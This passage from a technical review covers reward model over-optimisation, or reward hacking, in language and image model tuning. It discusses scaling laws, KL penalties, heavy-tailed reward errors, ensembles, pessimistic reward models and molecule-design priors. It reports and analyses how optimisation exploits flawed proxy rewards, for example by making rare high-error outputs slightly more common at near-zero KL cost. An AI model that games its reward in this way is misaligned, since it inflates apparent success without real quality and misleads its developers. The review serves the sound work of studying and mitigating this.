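Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

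Later work confirmed the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The same pattern appears in these methods, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

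Aouad and colleagues also filled a gap, since Gao and colleagues had found no clean relationship between the gold reward and the amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K and M comparisons, they prove that

average gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain cannot exceed what the KL budget allows or what the data can reveal. With p at 1, 600 comparisons support a KL budget of about 7.1, and 300,000 support about 13.3. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

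They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a generator. Their theory is also better at explaining why the true reward stops rising than why it falls, because the proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given the data, and maximising that never makes the average result worse.

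### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but Liang and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that the penalty mainly slows training.

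Other experiments are more favourable to the penalty. Singhal and colleagues found that chat models trained without it won fewer comparisons than those trained with it. Coste and colleagues eliminated over-optimisation of a single reward model with a penalty coefficient of 0.2, but this significantly reduced final performance. These findings may be compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalised model that ends training closer to its starting point can be better than an unpenalised one, even if the two would be equally good at the same distance.

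The method of optimisation also matters. Kang and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to DDPO and DRaFT and compared them with SQDF, which has its own penalty. At most strengths, SQDF offered better combinations of reward, fit to the prompt and diversity. Developers who see a collapse may therefore gain more from changing the optimiser than from searching for a better penalty strength.

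### Choosing when to stop

The table, calculated from the formulas of Gao and colleagues, shows what share of the greatest possible gain in gold reward remains if developers stop at some multiple of the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
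| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early by a given factor does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor. But this result comes from smooth curves for a single learned reward. A composite reward can cause a sudden collapse, and then stopping even slightly late may do serious harm.

Finding the peak is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after it. A KL limit that works for one method may not suit another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result. The limit also depends on the size of the reward model and its training data. The peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers might be able to find the limit with a small generator and apply it to a larger one, but the experiments covered only two generator sizes. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold reward itself. Their formula indicates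 how the limit should grow with the data, but developers still need a held-out measure to find the limit.

The number of training steps is no better a guide, because different runs failed at very different points. In the brevity run, Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered from an early collapse, so stopping early could have preserved one of its worst versions.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty works best when very large errors in the reward are extremely rare. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in the true reward. The other half is noise, but the true reward keeps rising with further optimisation.

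Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², and errors are unrelated to quality. Outputs with errors above t then have an average error of 2t. A tuned model can produce these outputs slightly more often while behaving like the reference model almost everywhere else.

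| Threshold t | Share before tuning | Share after tuning | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest rise if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 2,000 | 0.00003 | 0.007 |

The proxy reward grows while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no β is large enough to prevent that growth. The model's true quality stays where it was before tuning. The last column applies the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' bound to normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With these errors, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny rise.

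One heavy-tailed term in a composite reward is enough to cause the problem. Lowering the term's weight does not help because it only rescales the errors, but capping its score removes the tail. However, the result is about which models are possible, and training may never reach them. A generator that samples a few million outputs is very unlikely to produce one that occurs once in 10¹⁸ samples.

### Ensembles of reward models

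Coste and colleagues tried to make a learned reward harder to exploit by training five reward models and combining their scores. They compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third rule penalises answers on which the models disagree. With a multiple of 0.5, the rules work like this:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
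|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All models overrate it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lowest score and the variance penalty both reject the second answer, but no rule rejects the third.

The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model of seven billion parameters. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to simulate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's rewards led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. With proximal policy optimisation, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented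 it only with a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it caused no notable loss of performance.

All five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, differing only in their random seeds, so they are likely to share some errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and explains that every member may make the same mistake on unfamiliar answers. For example, if the preference data favour long answers, all five models can learn to favour them, and their agreement will be mistaken for confidence.

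### Distance is a crude measure of risk

A KL penalty treats all departures from the reference model alike, although a reward model may score some new answers accurately and others poorly. The same paper on behaviour-supported regularisation tests this by separating answers according to whether they contain any token that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when answers contained no such token, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when they did. Answers with such tokens also became more common as training continued. The paper's method gives these tokens the lowest possible value and does not penalise departures from the reference model that use only familiar tokens. In its experiments, this prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles.

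Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that KL penalties are too weak against some bad policies and too strict with some good ones, so they repair the reward model instead. Their procedure repeatedly finds the answers that the current reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to reference answers, while requiring the model to keep predicting the preference data. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then trained a generator on the repaired reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the original data but performed about as well as, or better than, existing methods that use such a penalty. This suggests that moving far from the original data is not harmful in itself if the reward remains accurate there.

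### Priors and diversity filters in molecule design

Chemists face the same problem when they optimise imperfect scores. REINVENT, a widely used method for generating molecules, starts from a prior, a language model trained on known molecules written as text. It then trains a copy to match a target that combines the prior's likelihood with the score:

log π_target(x) = log π_prior(x) + k·S(x)

Here S is the score of molecule x, and k is the weight on that score. The formula has the same form as the exponential tilt, with k in place of 1/β. If k is 20, a molecule that is a thousand times less likely than another under the prior needs a score 0.35 higher to reach the same target.

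*ACEGEN* (Bou, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of REINVENT and other algorithms on 23 design tasks, with a limit of 10,000 molecules per task. One version had settings tuned for the benchmark, which weakened the influence of the prior. In a task that rewards similarity to albuterol, an asthma drug, it scored 0.90 for how quickly it found ten good molecules, compared with 0.69 for the original settings. But across the benchmark, a smaller share of its molecules passed filters for oiliness, size, flexibility and unfamiliar arrangements of atoms. The same was true of three other algorithms with weaker regularisation. Bou and colleagues attribute this to the weaker regularisation, though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

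A prior does not stop a generator from producing many variations on one successful molecule. A diversity filter discourages this by grouping high-scoring molecules, for instance by their core structure, and withholding the reward from new members once a group is full. If each group can hold 25 molecules, the 26th variation on a structure that scores 0.9 earns nothing, so a different structure that scores 0.7 earns more. The score only roughly predicts what will work in the laboratory, so a varied set of candidates is more likely to include a useful one.

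However, such a filter cannot distinguish useful groups from useless ones. If the score favours greasy chains, the generator can fill one group after another with different kinds of greasy chain. Prakash and colleagues' crystal generator similarly earned credit for novelty by rearranging single elements.

### Why limits do not correct the weights

Wang and colleagues distinguish between the flaws in a reward and the optimisation that amplifies them. Most of the methods here act on the optimisation. Ensembles and repaired reward models also correct errors in a learned term, but developers cannot use them to work out how much weight that term should have. For example, five exact measurements of an answer's length would agree even if the developers had weighted brevity badly.

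Under the tilt formula, β affects how strongly tuning favours the higher-scoring of two outputs, but not which one it favours. In the opening example, the degenerate picture has a higher reward than the ordinary one, so tuning makes it more common relative to the ordinary one at every β.

Reducing the style weight from 2 to 1 changes the three rewards to 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. With β at 0.05, the share of degenerate pictures falls from 99.9% to about one in 6,400, and the generator makes the better picture 86% of the time.
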